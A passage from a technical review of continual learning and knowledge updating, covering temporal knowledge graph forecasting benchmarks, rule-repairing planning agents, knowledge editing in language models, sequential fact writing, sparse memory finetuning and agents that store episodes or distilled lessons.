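The confidence is f + g, limited to the range from 0 to 1. To fit the six parameters of each rule, the program goes through the training data date by date, records which of the rule's predictions came true, and minimises the squared error. A duty that ends with the post gets a large λ, and one that lasts gets a small λ. The program learns a separate rate of forgetting for each rule, whereas the windows and step sizes of the earlier theory apply to all the learner's knowledge.

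When several rules support an answer, the program combines their confidences roughly as if the rules were independent. Two rules with confidences of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, before the program discounts the weaker rule. Each prediction can be traced to the rules that support it. For example, in predicting whom a politician would consult on one day in 2014, the program ranked the correct person first, mainly because the politician had announced four days earlier an intention to meet that person. RE-GCN, a neural method that used only the previous three days of data, ranked the same person eighth.

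The comparison covered 11 methods and two simple baselines on nine datasets. CountTRuCoLa had the highest MRR on four datasets. However, it only tied with the recurrency baseline on YAGO, and on the largest dataset only one other entry, a very simple baseline, finished within the time and memory limits. CountTRuCoLa came second on three datasets, third on ICEWS14 and fourth on ICEWS18. CognTKE, a neural method that follows chains of up to four facts, beat CountTRuCoLa on four datasets but ran out of memory on the three largest.

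Removing parts of the program shows where the score comes from. These are MRRs in percent.

| Version | WIKI | ICEWS14 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition rules only | 82.6 | 35.6 |
| All xy-rules | 82.5 | 42.8 |
| All four kinds | 82.6 | 45.0 |
| All four kinds, confidence independent of time | 68.0 | 39.9 |

On WIKI, rules that link different relations add nothing, while knowing how recent a fact is adds almost 15 points. On ICEWS14, linking relations adds about seven points, the clearest evidence in these benchmarks that abstraction improves forecasts, but predicting only that past facts will repeat still gets four fifths of the full score.

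### How much of a high score is repetition

Results from late 2026 follow the same pattern. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Selective State-Space Memory for Temporal Knowledge Graph Extrapolation*, published in November, combine a neural summary of each entity's history with a component that favours past answers. Their model, MS3M, has an MRR of 47.8 on ICEWS14, 35.8 on ICEWS18 and 84.3 on WIKI, the best in their comparison. It scores 89.8 on YAGO and 24.3 on GDELT, slightly less than the recurrency baseline of 2024, which the comparison leaves out. (The YAGO figures may not be fully comparable, since the two papers give very different scores for RE-GCN.)

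Xu and colleagues also grouped the ICEWS14 questions by whether and when the answer had occurred before. MS3M scores 75.8 when the answer is among the subject's recent events, 38.2 when it occurred with the same subject and relation longer ago, and 14.4 when it is new. Questions with new answers make up 38 percent of the total but contribute only about 11 percent of the total score.

*TKGB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a program performs by replaying frequent answers, without learning or using dates. On average, the program reached 81 percent of a leading method's Hits@10, the share of questions with the correct answer in the top ten. It scored this high because many subjects have few past answers for a given relation. On ICEWS14, 43 percent of questions have between one and ten past answers, so a program can list them all. The rule learner TLogic has a Hits@10 of 98.1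 percent when the correct answer is in such a short list, and 46.0 percent on the remaining questions.

The same researchers built new datasets from news events, with tests that a method should not be able to pass by repetition alone. One test includes both current and expired answers, like the question of who runs the Lisbon office after Ben's appointment. On political data in daily steps, TNT, a method that learns a list of numbers for each entity and date, ranked 63 percent of current answers and 73 percent of expired ones in the top ten (Hits@10). RE-GCN and CognTKE ranked few expired answers highly, but hardly any current ones either. None of the five methods in this test reliably distinguished current answers from expired ones.

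Another test keeps only answers that are not among the subject's most frequent ones. On the daily political data, CognTKE had an MRR of 42.8, while no other method reached 10. On the same kind of data in yearly steps, its MRR was only 3.9. Its chains of facts evidently capture something beyond frequency, but only when the data preserve the order of events in detail.

### What a test of abstraction would need

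A method may score low on new answers even if it has learned the relation, because the graph may lack the information needed to predict them. For example, nothing in the graph indicated Marta's next club. In a useful test, the correct answers would be new for the subject but follow from other facts through a relation seen elsewhere, and the expired answer would be among the candidates. The test would also have to change some of the relations themselves. In the CountTRuCoLa paper, Gastinger and colleagues call for work on which existing questions require complex reasoning and whether the datasets contain the information to answer them.

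The test period should also be long enough for learning to continue. *HiTS-CL* (2026) uses a longer test period, training on the first 30 percent of each dataset and testing on the last 65 percent. On ICEWS14, the test period lasts 231 days, and 2,149 of the 7,218 entities first appear during it.

With artificial data, researchers know exactly what changed. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting under Distribution Shifts*, Özdemir, Gastinger and colleagues (2026) tested five learned methods and two repetition baselines on artificial graphs with 2,500 entities and 100 time steps. They compared the scores with those of an "oracle" that predicts from the probabilities used to generate the data. When past facts tended to recur, the recurrency baseline matched the oracle. When facts instead arose mainly between members of the same hidden group, that baseline reached 5 percent of the oracle's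 score, and the best learned method, DiMNet, reached 88 percent.

The researchers then reorganised half of the group structure shortly before the end of training. DiMNet fell to 48 percent of the oracle's score, and CognTKE, the best after the change, fell from 79 to 59 percent. Only the membership of the groups changed. The relation stayed the same, since members of a group still interacted with each other. This is like replacing many managers at once while keeping the budget rule. All five learned methods lost accuracy, so they had apparently tied the pattern to particular entities. However, the oracle knew the new groups immediately, while the average entity appeared only about 1.5 times between the change and the start of the test. Even a learner with the right abstraction could not have identified every group from so few appearances.

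### Agents that repair their own rules

Unlike a forecaster, which has to wait for evidence, an agent that acts can look for it. Karia, Verma and colleagues (2024) built such an agent, CLaP, in *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings*. It describes the world with predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of objects, such as "the robot is holding the box". For every action, it learns the preconditions, the possible effects and the probability of each effect. For example, a robot can pick up a box only if it is in the same place as the box and its gripper is empty. If the gripper is slippery, the robot might end up holding the box 90 percent of the time and fail the other 10 percent. These rules use variables instead of the names of particular objects, so they also apply in a warehouse with more boxes.

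CLaP compares every outcome with its model. If the model rules an outcome out, CLaP marks the predicate responsible as unknown, for that action only. A change in probabilities is harder to notice, because every single outcome is still possible. CLaP therefore counts the effects of each action and, after more than 100 observations, calculates

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected

Suppose the gripper fails 40 times in 200 attempts instead of the expected 20. Then χ² = 20²/20 + 20²/180 ≈ 22. Chance alone produces a value above 3.8 only one time in twenty, so CLaP discards its old estimate for that action and starts a new one. If its plans keep failing, or the model contains no route to the goal, CLaP explores at random until something contradicts the model.

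To repair a marked predicate, CLaP writes versions of the model that differ only in that predicate. For instance, one version may require a full gripper for putting a box down, while another does not. A planning program then finds a plan for which two versions predict different results. CLaP carries out the plan and drops the version that turns out wrong. It leaves everything it has not marked unchanged.

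In the Lisbon example, this would help such an agent tell an exception from a new rule. After head office signs one Lisbon budget, the agent could check who signs in Porto. But it could store an exception for Lisbon only if one of its predicates distinguished Lisbon from the other offices.

Karia and colleagues tested CLaP in four simulated domains: driving with a risk of flat tyres, emergency response, lifts, and stacking blocks. The largest had 13 predicates and ten actions. CLaP faced five tasks in each domain, with 100,000 steps per task. Before each new task, the researchers changed the preconditions or effects of one action without telling it. CLaP solved more tasks than Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of actions by trial and error, and its plans came close to those of a planner that knew every change. It also beat a version that relearned its whole model after any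 contradiction. In the lift domain, that version used up its steps on actions irrelevant to the task and did worse than Q-learning. In the driving domain, with only two actions to relearn, selective repair gained little.

A smaller experiment measured the effect of CLaP's χ² test for changed probabilities. One lever initially succeeded 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent. After 1,000 steps, these rates changed to 10 and 90 percent. CLaP reached the goal about 1,550 times in 2,000 steps. The version without the test kept using the first lever and reached the goal about 950 times.

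### Inventing new predicates

CLaP can rearrange its predicates but not add to them. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates new predicates while it acts. At each step, the agent predicts which facts will become true or false. If something happens that it did not predict, it constructs rules that would explain the event. If a predicted event does not happen, it deletes the rules that led to the prediction.

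The agent builds rules from templates such as

P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z), R(Z, Y)

which links X to Y through some Z. If no existing predicate fits a place in the template, the agent invents one and tries to define it from simpler predicates, down to a fixed depth. It keeps a register of its inventions so that it can reuse them. In a game where a character must cross a grid without stepping into lava, it invented a predicate that amounts to "moving" and used it both in the rule for changing position and in the rule for dying.

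On a ten-by-ten grid, the agent had a stable model of 43 rules after 23 steps and reached the goal on its second attempt. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network by trial and error, first succeeded on attempt 129 and did so consistently only from about attempt 300. The rules also worked on a larger grid without further learning, because they refer to neighbouring squares rather than particular positions.

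The comparison is uneven, and Crespo-Fernández and colleagues expected a logical learner to win on a grid. Their agent received the game as a list of facts, along with basic predicates, their types and the rule templates, while PPO had to learn from images. The game's rules also never changed, so the agent revised its model only to learn them, which is easier than handling drift. Their proof that the agent will find a correct set of rules, if the templates can express one, assumes that a correct rule never makes a false prediction. In a changing world, a rule can be correct for years and then stop holding, or fail once because Ben is on holiday, and this agent would delete it in both cases.

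Both agents observe the full state of a small world in which someone has already decided what counts as an object and which basic relations matter, so neither has to find its own symbols. Agents based on language models can avoid hand-made predicates by storing what they learn in ordinary sentences, but a program that reasons with explicit rules cannot start until its objects and relations are defined. For the Lisbon office, someone would have to establish that Ana is a person, that "runs" and "signs for" are separate relations, and that the "Ms Silva" in one document is the Ana in another.

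## Writing new facts into a language model's weights

A program with explicit rules can work out who signs the Lisbon budget from who runs the office, so one new triple corrects both answers. A language model does not store that triple in a separate place. To teach it that Ben has replaced Ana, developers train it on sentences about Ben, which makes those sentences more likely but may change nothing else. A person who knows that Ben runs the Lisbon office also knows which office Ben runs, who now signs its budget, and that its address has not changed. Researchers ask models questions about such related facts to test whether they have learned the new fact or only the sentences.

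### The consequences of one changed fact

Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models trained on "A is B" often fail on questions that require "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. A model trained on "The head of the Lisbon office is Ben" may complete that sentence correctly but fail to name the office Ben heads. Most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so the sentence trains the model to produce "Ben" after "Lisbon office" but not "Lisbon office" after "Ben". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a fair test has to use the proper inverse of the relation, because swapping A and B does not always give a true statement. For example, "Ana is a manager" does not imply that any given manager is Ana.

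Models do better on reversed questions if they are trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined how this works on four sets of reversal questions. This training helped only when it made the model predict the first entity as well as the second. They found little evidence that the model then held one fact it could read in both directions. The model's internal representations looked more like two separate entries, one per direction. If that is right, Ben's appointment makes two of the model's entries false, and correcting one would leave the other unchanged.

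Knowledge editing methods change a single fact in a trained model by making a small, targeted change to its weights. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) named the other changes that must follow from an edit "ripple effects". Some edits have more ripple effects than others. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France should also change the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city's inhabitants, whereas giving the musician Prince another brother affects only a few facts about his family.

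The RippleEdits benchmark contains 5,000 edits with questions of six kinds. After an edit that gives Prince a new brother, the model should identify Prince as that brother's sibling and be able to give the profession of Prince's brother. It should give the new answer when a question refers to Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records or as Prince Roger Nelson. It should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister, and its answer about his mother should not change. The editing methods of 2023 changed the target fact reliably but failed most of these tests. Larger models did better, and edits to famous people and places caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

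### How editors score in 2026

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer methods, making 839 edits in sequence. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. ROME dates from 2022, and JNO is their own method.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical consequences | Two-step reasoning | Other names for the subject | Unrelated facts about the subject |
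|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

Since ROME, editors have become better at updating the consequences of a new fact, but even the best one gets about four in ten two-step questions wrong. These scores also include help that a model would not get from a single announcement. Before each edit, a separate procedure used logical rules to generate related facts that should change, and every method wrote those into the model too, so part of the inference happened outside the model. On the other hand, the edits are false statements with randomly chosen answers, which may be harder to fit with a model's other knowledge than a real appointment.

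Simple linear algebra shows why one edit both misses related facts and damages others. Many editors treat a layer of the network as a table W that turns a key k, the layer's representation of a question's subject, into a value v = Wk that leads to the answer. The smallest change that makes the layer produce a new value v* is

Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ/‖k‖²

For another key k′ of the same length, the value then moves by (v* − Wk) multiplied by the cosine of the angle between k and k′. If the cosine is 0.5, a fact that should have stayed the same gets half the change. For example, the keys for an office's manager and its address are likely to be close because both concern the same office, but an edit to the manager should leave the address unchanged. A related fact that should change also moves, but towards the edited fact's answer, which may be wrong for it.

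Huang and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, more often damaged facts that should have been preserved when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. Related facts that needed to change did so correctly most often at a moderate distance, and less often when the keys were very close but the answers had to differ. These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the distances. Averaged over five editing methods, 63 percent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, while 65 percent of those that should have stayed the same became wrong. JNO reduces both kinds of error by choosing the new values for a group of related facts together. It rejected 3.7 percent of requests because the planned edit looked unreliable.

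Other ways of adding facts have the same weakness. Shah, Ghazi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, added facts from artificial knowledge graphs to trained models. The models could retrieve single facts but struggled to combine several. Models that fill in masked words in any order suffer less from the reversal curse, so they might do better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports logical-consequence scores of 33 and 50 percent for two such models, but these scores come from nine and eight edits, too few for a comparison.

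### Twenty facts, one at a time

Model editors are scored against knowledge the model already had, but a model that learns from a stream must also keep the facts it has just learned. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* by writing twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, one after another. For each fact, they trained a small LoRA update, merged it into the weights, and started the next fact from the resulting model.

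They compared training on repeated statements, where the same statement of a fact appeared many times in two formats, with training on varied examples, which were 24 different restatements of the fact. The test questions, which the model never saw in training, were of five types: recall, recall in other words, application of the fact, combination with other knowledge, and counterfactual reasoning. They left out the counterfactual questions when measuring how much the model retained.

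After all twenty writes, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about earlier facts when every write had used repeated statements, and 46 percent when every write had used varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, it correctly answered 2.9 and 36.8 percent, respectively.

The kinds of text already differed in their effects after a single write. O'Neill and colleagues scored every answer both strictly and leniently, and used the gap between the two scores as a sign that a model could recite a fact without being able to use it. Repeated statements produced a wide gap, and training on them for 192 steps instead of 24 did not improve application, combination or counterfactual answers. Training on 24 different recall and restatement examples, also for 192 steps, reduced the gap to 5.4 percentage points, although none of these examples stated the conclusions that the test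 questions asked for.

The pattern held across training methods. The researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning and three forms of distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's predictions, and updated either all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. Across the 15 usable combinations, a wider gap after one write tended to come with lower retention after twenty (correlation −0.68, 95 percent interval −0.88 to −0.29). How well a model can use one new fact is therefore a fair predictor of how well it will keep many, though the interval is wide.

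To find out what protects an old fact, O'Neill and colleagues varied the training text for earlier and later facts separately. Changing the text for the later facts changed accuracy on the earlier ones by 37.6 points, while changing the text for the earlier facts had a much smaller effect. Teaching the model about Ben's appointment carefully would therefore do little to preserve that fact if the next twenty announcements were taught by word-for-word repetition.

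### Forgotten facts that are still there

When the model failed every question about a fact, the fact had usually left a trace. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability of each original statement before it was written, just after, and at the end of the stream:

share retained = (log p_end − log p_before)/(log p_written − log p_before)

For the facts on which the model failed every question after training on repeated statements, the median share was 69 percent. Of the wrong answers about them, 68.8 percent contained material from a fact written later. Later facts were displacing earlier ones, and the model had not reverted to its original answers.

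Because log-probability is a logarithmic scale, a model can keep 69 percent of the rise and still give a statement a much lower probability than it did just after learning it. For example, if learning raises a statement's log-probability from −20 to −2 and the model keeps 69 percent of that rise, the final value is about −7.6. The statement is then about 250,000 times as likely as before the model learned it, but about 265 times less likely than just afterwards. The model can easily give a newer fact as its answer instead. The measurement also covers only one sentence per fact, and the researchers did not show that further training or a different prompt could recover the answers.

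Similarly, an edit that changes a model's answer from "Ana" to "Ben" may leave the old fact in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues cite 2026 work by Ali Holmov and others, who reversed more than 70 percent of edits made with ROME and a related method by masking fewer than 10 percent of the edited weights.

If new facts crowd out old ones because successive updates overlap, keeping the updates apart should help. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with an existing method called O-LoRA. Each LoRA update reads its input through a matrix A, and O-LoRA adds a penalty to the training loss,

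λ Σ ‖Aᵢ A_newᵀ‖²

where the sum runs over all earlier updates. The penalty is zero when the directions that the new update reads are at right angles to all those that the earlier ones read. In the experiment it reduced the overlap, but the model did not retain more than an otherwise identical one trained without the penalty. One possible reason is that the formula compares updates only with each other. A question about the first fact still passes through the twentieth update, and nothing in the penalty requires that update to leave the question alone.

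Even with varied examples, twenty such writes lowered the model's accuracy on 100 unrelated items, mostly school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. The model could still use facts in its prompt, but its accuracy at applying an unfamiliar invented fact given there, or combining it with others, fell from 83.3 to 73.9 percent.

### Varied wording and abstraction

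Varied restatement resembles Abstraction-Augmented Training in that both prevent a model from fitting a single surface form. But varied restatement changes the wording of the relation and keeps the names, which masking removes. For example, 24 restatements of "Ben runs the Lisbon office" would all mention Ben and Lisbon. Because they all state the same fact about particular entities, a model could learn that fact thoroughly without learning any rule about budgets.

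The theory of Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of a single-layer transformer also covers replay, suggests that varied wording can even make a model rely more on names. In their model, every word s in a prompt has an entry y(o, s) for each possible answer o, and the score of an answer is the attention-weighted sum of these entries:

score(o) = Σ aₛ · y(o, s)

The attention aₛ to a word provably grows with the overall size of the word's entries. A word that appears with only a few different answers acquires larger entries, and therefore more attention, than a word that appears with many. If a training set describes each person in several ways, each phrase such as "studied at" occurs with more people and more answers, so it gets less attention and the person's name gets more.

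Experiments with invented biographies of 100,000 people are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on either one or five biographies per person. With one, it correctly predicted the first token of an answer 95.8 percent of the time in wordings it had trained on, and 15.4 percent in new ones. With five, the figures were 95.4 and 94.7 percent, and the model paid more attention to names. The explanation does not apply directly to O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. Each write there concerned one fact, so adding phrases did not in itself make a phrase appear with a wider range of answers.

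Part of the benefit of varied examples may also come from changing the weights less. O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the updates, and 24 steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on different ones. Forgetting increases with the size of the change. It is also unclear how much of the forgetting was specific to the facts and how much was general damage to the model. Researchers could test whether variety helps apart from update size by rescaling the updates to the same size. To test abstraction, they would have to add restatements with masked names, then ask the model about consequences that follow from a rule.

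The twenty facts contradicted Qwen3's existing knowledge, so training had to override it. But every fact in the stream still counted as true at the end, so the experiment does not show whether varied wording helps or hinders when a later announcement replaces an earlier one. ImprintBench, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, includes outdated information and questions that combine new facts with old knowledge.

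### Why replay works where penalties fail

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that penalties only delay forgetting, while replay changes where training ends up, follows from how the single-layer model updates its entries. After each example, the entry for answer o and word s changes by

η · aₛ · [1(o is correct) − p(o)]

where η is the learning rate and p(o) is the model's probability for that answer. Only words in the example are updated. "Porto" keeps its entries while the model reads about Lisbon, but words that occur everywhere, such as "runs" and "office", move towards the answers in the new text. This fits the finding that a forgotten statement can remain fairly likely while a question about it brings up a newer fact.

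A regularization penalty adds a term that pulls each entry back towards its old value:

−η · k · w(o, s) · [y(o, s) − y_old(o, s)]

Here k is the strength of the penalty and w(o, s) is the estimated importance of the entry to earlier knowledge. The penalty can in principle preserve some of that knowledge, because training settles where the pull of the old value balances the pull of the new data. But Wang and colleagues argue that what the model knew about a word survives only if every one of the word's entries has a substantial importance weight, and that this does not happen in a model that stores many facts in a limited number of parameters.

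With replay, if a share α of the training text is new, the average answer that a word predicts becomes

(1 − α) × average in old text + α × average in new text

When 10 percent of the training text is old, the old answers keep a tenth of the weight however long training lasts. Other words in the prompt, such as a surname that belongs to one person, can then lead the model to favour the right answer.

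The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers whose first token was correct after it learned facts about 20,000 new people. Replayed text made up 10 percent of the training data. The penalty is elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, tested at three strengths.

| Method | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.2 | 95.4 |
| Penalty on changes | 12.6–23.2 | 93.4–95.2 |
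| Replay generated by the old model (STOC) | 64.7 | 95.5 |
| Replay of two real texts for half the people | 82.8 | 95.6 |
| Replay of one real text for everyone | 94.2 | 95.5 |

The penalty did not help at any strength, and it also reduced how often the model gave a new answer in full. For real text, breadth mattered more than repetition. Replaying texts about half the people also seems to have protected what the model knew about the other half. If accuracy was about 94 percent for the people in the replayed texts, it must have been about 71 percent for those left out, compared with 25 percent without replay. As in the sequence of twenty facts, what a model keeps depends heavily on the rest of its later training data, not only on whether that data repeats an old fact.

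These experiments stopped once the model had learned the new facts, so they do not test the theory's claims about the end point of very long training. The theory also does not describe how several layers combine words into larger concepts, which is presumably where a relational abstraction would have to form.

### A few weights for each fact

Interference might also fall if each fact had its own small set of weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model compares its internal state with the slots' keys, picks the best 32 for each of four attention heads, and takes a weighted average of the values stored there. To learn a fact, it changes only the slots that the new text uses unusually heavily. Each slot's score is

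(share of reads in the new text) × log[(B + 1)/(Bᵢ + 1)]

where B is the number of batches in a sample of general text and Bᵢ is how many of them read slot i. The sample had 1,000 batches. A slot with 3 percent of the reads that every batch also used scores 0, while a slot with 1 percent that only nine batches used scores 0.046. Training then updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

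Lin and colleagues taught a language model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using paraphrases of each. To measure forgetting, they tested it on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. Its score fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse updates. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. Since all three methods used paraphrases, varied wording alone does not prevent severe forgetting. The sparse method also used a simpler optimizer than the others. With that optimizer, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less but also learned less, so the optimizer does not explain the whole difference.

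A later test on a smaller model was less favourable. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to the already trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, then finetuned it on medical exam questions and measured forgetting with trivia questions.

| Method | Medical questions, % correct | Trivia questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
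| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 |

Sparse updates almost eliminated the forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as with the other methods. When Gupta and colleagues replaced existing layers with the memory instead of adding it beside them, the model learned even less and forgot more.

The model also seems to store facts by entity. Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 slots that the model read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the test question, and it often read them at the ends of names. For some facts, updating 25 slots was enough to produce the right answer. After an update about Ben, the answer to "Who signs the Lisbon budget?" could change only if the model read some of the updated slots when processing that question. Neither study tested consequences of this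 kind.

*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) took the separation further, with a memory whose addresses depend only on the last two or three tokens of the text. A small trained network writes new information into an overlay on this memory, without any gradient steps, and deleting the overlay restores the original model exactly. In a prototype with 0.6 billion parameters, all 16 test facts survived a second round of writing, compared with two to four when ordinary training updated the same memory. But when Wu paraphrased the questions, the model did no better than with an empty memory. A reworded question leads to different addresses, so the model couldn't retrieve the fact even though it was protected from interference.

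## Agents that store lessons or raw episodes

A language model can also learn from experience without any change to its weights. An agent is a language model that acts, for example by running commands, browsing websites or controlling a simulated robot. It can save text notes about its attempts and read them before the next task, and correcting one note doesn't change the others. The agent can keep episodes, which are raw records of single attempts, or rewrite several episodes into a shorter general lesson, which is called consolidation. A lesson is often a relational abstraction in ordinary words, so researchers can use these agents to compare storing instances with storing abstractions fairly directly. Studies from 2026 provide evidence for each approach.

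### From a log to a lesson

Most agents of this kind repeat four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and records its actions, what happened after each one, and usually whether it succeeded.
2. The same model or another one distils a lesson from the record.
3. When a new task arrives, a search program finds the most relevant notes and adds them to the prompt.
4. Afterwards, the agent may add, delete or rewrite notes.

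In *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how such an agent chooses an action:

action ~ π(action | instructions, observation, retrieved notes)

Here π is the model, whose weights stay fixed. Only the notes change with experience, so the agent benefits from an episode only if the notes keep the useful part and the search finds it.

The table shows an episode from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. The task was to examine an alarm clock with a desk lamp. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the episode.

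| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Go to desk 1 | The agent sees an alarm clock, a bowl, a phone and other things |
| Take the alarm clock | The agent is holding the clock |
| Go to side table 2 | The agent sees a desk lamp, a phone and a keychain |
| Use the desk lamp | The lamp is on and the task is complete |

A lesson from this episode might be "To examine an object with a lamp, pick up the object, carry it to the lamp and switch the lamp on." It leaves out the desk and the side table, which may be elsewhere in the next house, and it works equally well for a book. But it has to keep the seemingly incidental detail that the agent was still holding the clock when it switched on the lamp. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes an agent with the false lesson that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The episode behind the lesson contradicted it, but the agent followed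 the lesson anyway and failed a task that it could solve without any memory.

In the Lisbon example, suppose an agent once got the budget signed by emailing it to Ana. After Ben takes over, an agent that copies this episode still emails Ana, while one that stored the lesson that budgets go to whoever runs the office looks up the current manager. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated notes often fail without warning because they still look relevant. A search for "Lisbon budget" finds the email to Ana as easily as it did before she left.

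### Lessons from other kinds of programming

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested whether coding agents benefit from memories of other kinds of programming. They used six benchmarks, ranging from short competition puzzles to repairs in large software projects and machine learning research. For each benchmark, the agent could use only memories from other benchmarks, and it received three of them per task. GPT-5-mini served as the agent and also wrote the memories, each from a single episode, in one of four formats:

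- A trajectory contains the agent's commands and their results.
- A workflow contains a goal and the reusable commands that achieve it.
- A summary describes what happened and why the attempt succeeded or failed.
- An insight gives general advice, without file names or other specifics.

A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of tasks. There were apparently 491 tasks in total.

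| Memory format | Tasks solved, % | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | – |
| Trajectory | 53.4 | 5 |
| Workflow | 53.8 | 7 |
| Summary | 54.6 | 11 |
| Insight | 56.0 | 18 |

The agent did better the more abstract its memories were, but the differences were small. Seven of the 18 extra tasks came from one benchmark on scientific programming. The largest gain in percentage points, 8.3 on machine learning research, seems to come from one extra task out of 12. Insights also helped two other models, by 2.6 and 1.8 points.

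GPT-5 classified the cases that the agent solved only with insights. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it, testing every change and keeping to the required output format. Algorithms from other tasks accounted for only 5.5 percent. In one case, the agent repaired Django, a large framework for building websites, with the help of an insight from the competition puzzles to write a quick test for each fix.

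The agent sometimes went wrong because it copied commands from trajectories. One log, from a task on predicting house prices, contained a command with an option that the installed software no longer accepted, followed by the error message. An agent guided by this log followed it too literally and failed. An agent succeeded when given an insight from the same benchmark, which was to check how the work would be evaluated and adapt to changes in the software. General advice can mislead agents too. One agent took a recommendation to check its work thoroughly as justification for a shortcut.

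Part of the difference between formats may come from the search, because the agent searched for trajectories using the task description but for the other formats using a plan that it wrote first. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared insights with one another. They had a model guess the original task from each insight, on the assumption that a more abstract insight reveals less about its origin. The results slightly favoured abstraction. On three of the benchmarks, the agent scored 53.4 percent with the 30 percent of insights that revealed least and 52.3 percent with the 30 percent that revealed most.

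### Learning how much to leave out

The right amount of detail depends on the next task, which the writer of a memory does not know. Liang and colleagues trained a small model, which they call a memory copilot, to write memories for a separate agent. For each episode, the copilot writes several versions that differ in structure and detail, and the agent tries them out on tasks. A version scores 0 if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds in T steps, the score is

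0.1 + 0.9 × (T_max − T)/(T_max − T_min)

where T_max and T_min are the largest and smallest numbers of steps. If these are 30 and 10, a success in 15 steps scores 0.775. The copilot then trains on pairs of versions from the same episode and becomes more likely to write the one that scored higher.

In ALFWorld rooms not used in training, an agent based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 56 percent of tasks without memory, 72 percent with raw episodes and 81 percent with the copilot's memories. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, raw episodes lowered the agent's average score from 19.2 to 17.6, while the copilot raised it to 29.2. The copilot's training matters as well as the format of the memories. A larger agent solved 90 percent of tasks in new ALFWorld rooms with the trained copilot and 84 percent with the same copilot model before training.

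Liang and colleagues then gave memories from ALFWorld to an agent in BabyAI, where it moves around a two-dimensional grid. The agent succeeded in 16.7 percent of tasks without memory, 13.5 percent with detailed memories and 17.7 percent with abstract ones. These percentages fit a test of 96 tasks, which would mean the agent completed three fewer tasks with detailed memories than without memory, and one more with abstract memories. Abstraction therefore avoided the harm from detailed memories but barely improved on having no memory. The full method uses detailed memories for tasks that resemble earlier ones and abstract memories for the rest, but the researchers set this rule by hand.

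### What repeated rewriting does

Many agents in use revise their lessons after every task, unlike the agents in these experiments. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of this constant revision. Its main test, ARC-AGI Stream, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The agent has to work out from a few examples how one grid turns into another and write a program that does it. Each puzzle combines one of six ways to select objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or moving them. The researchers therefore know exactly which puzzles belong together, and the rules never change.

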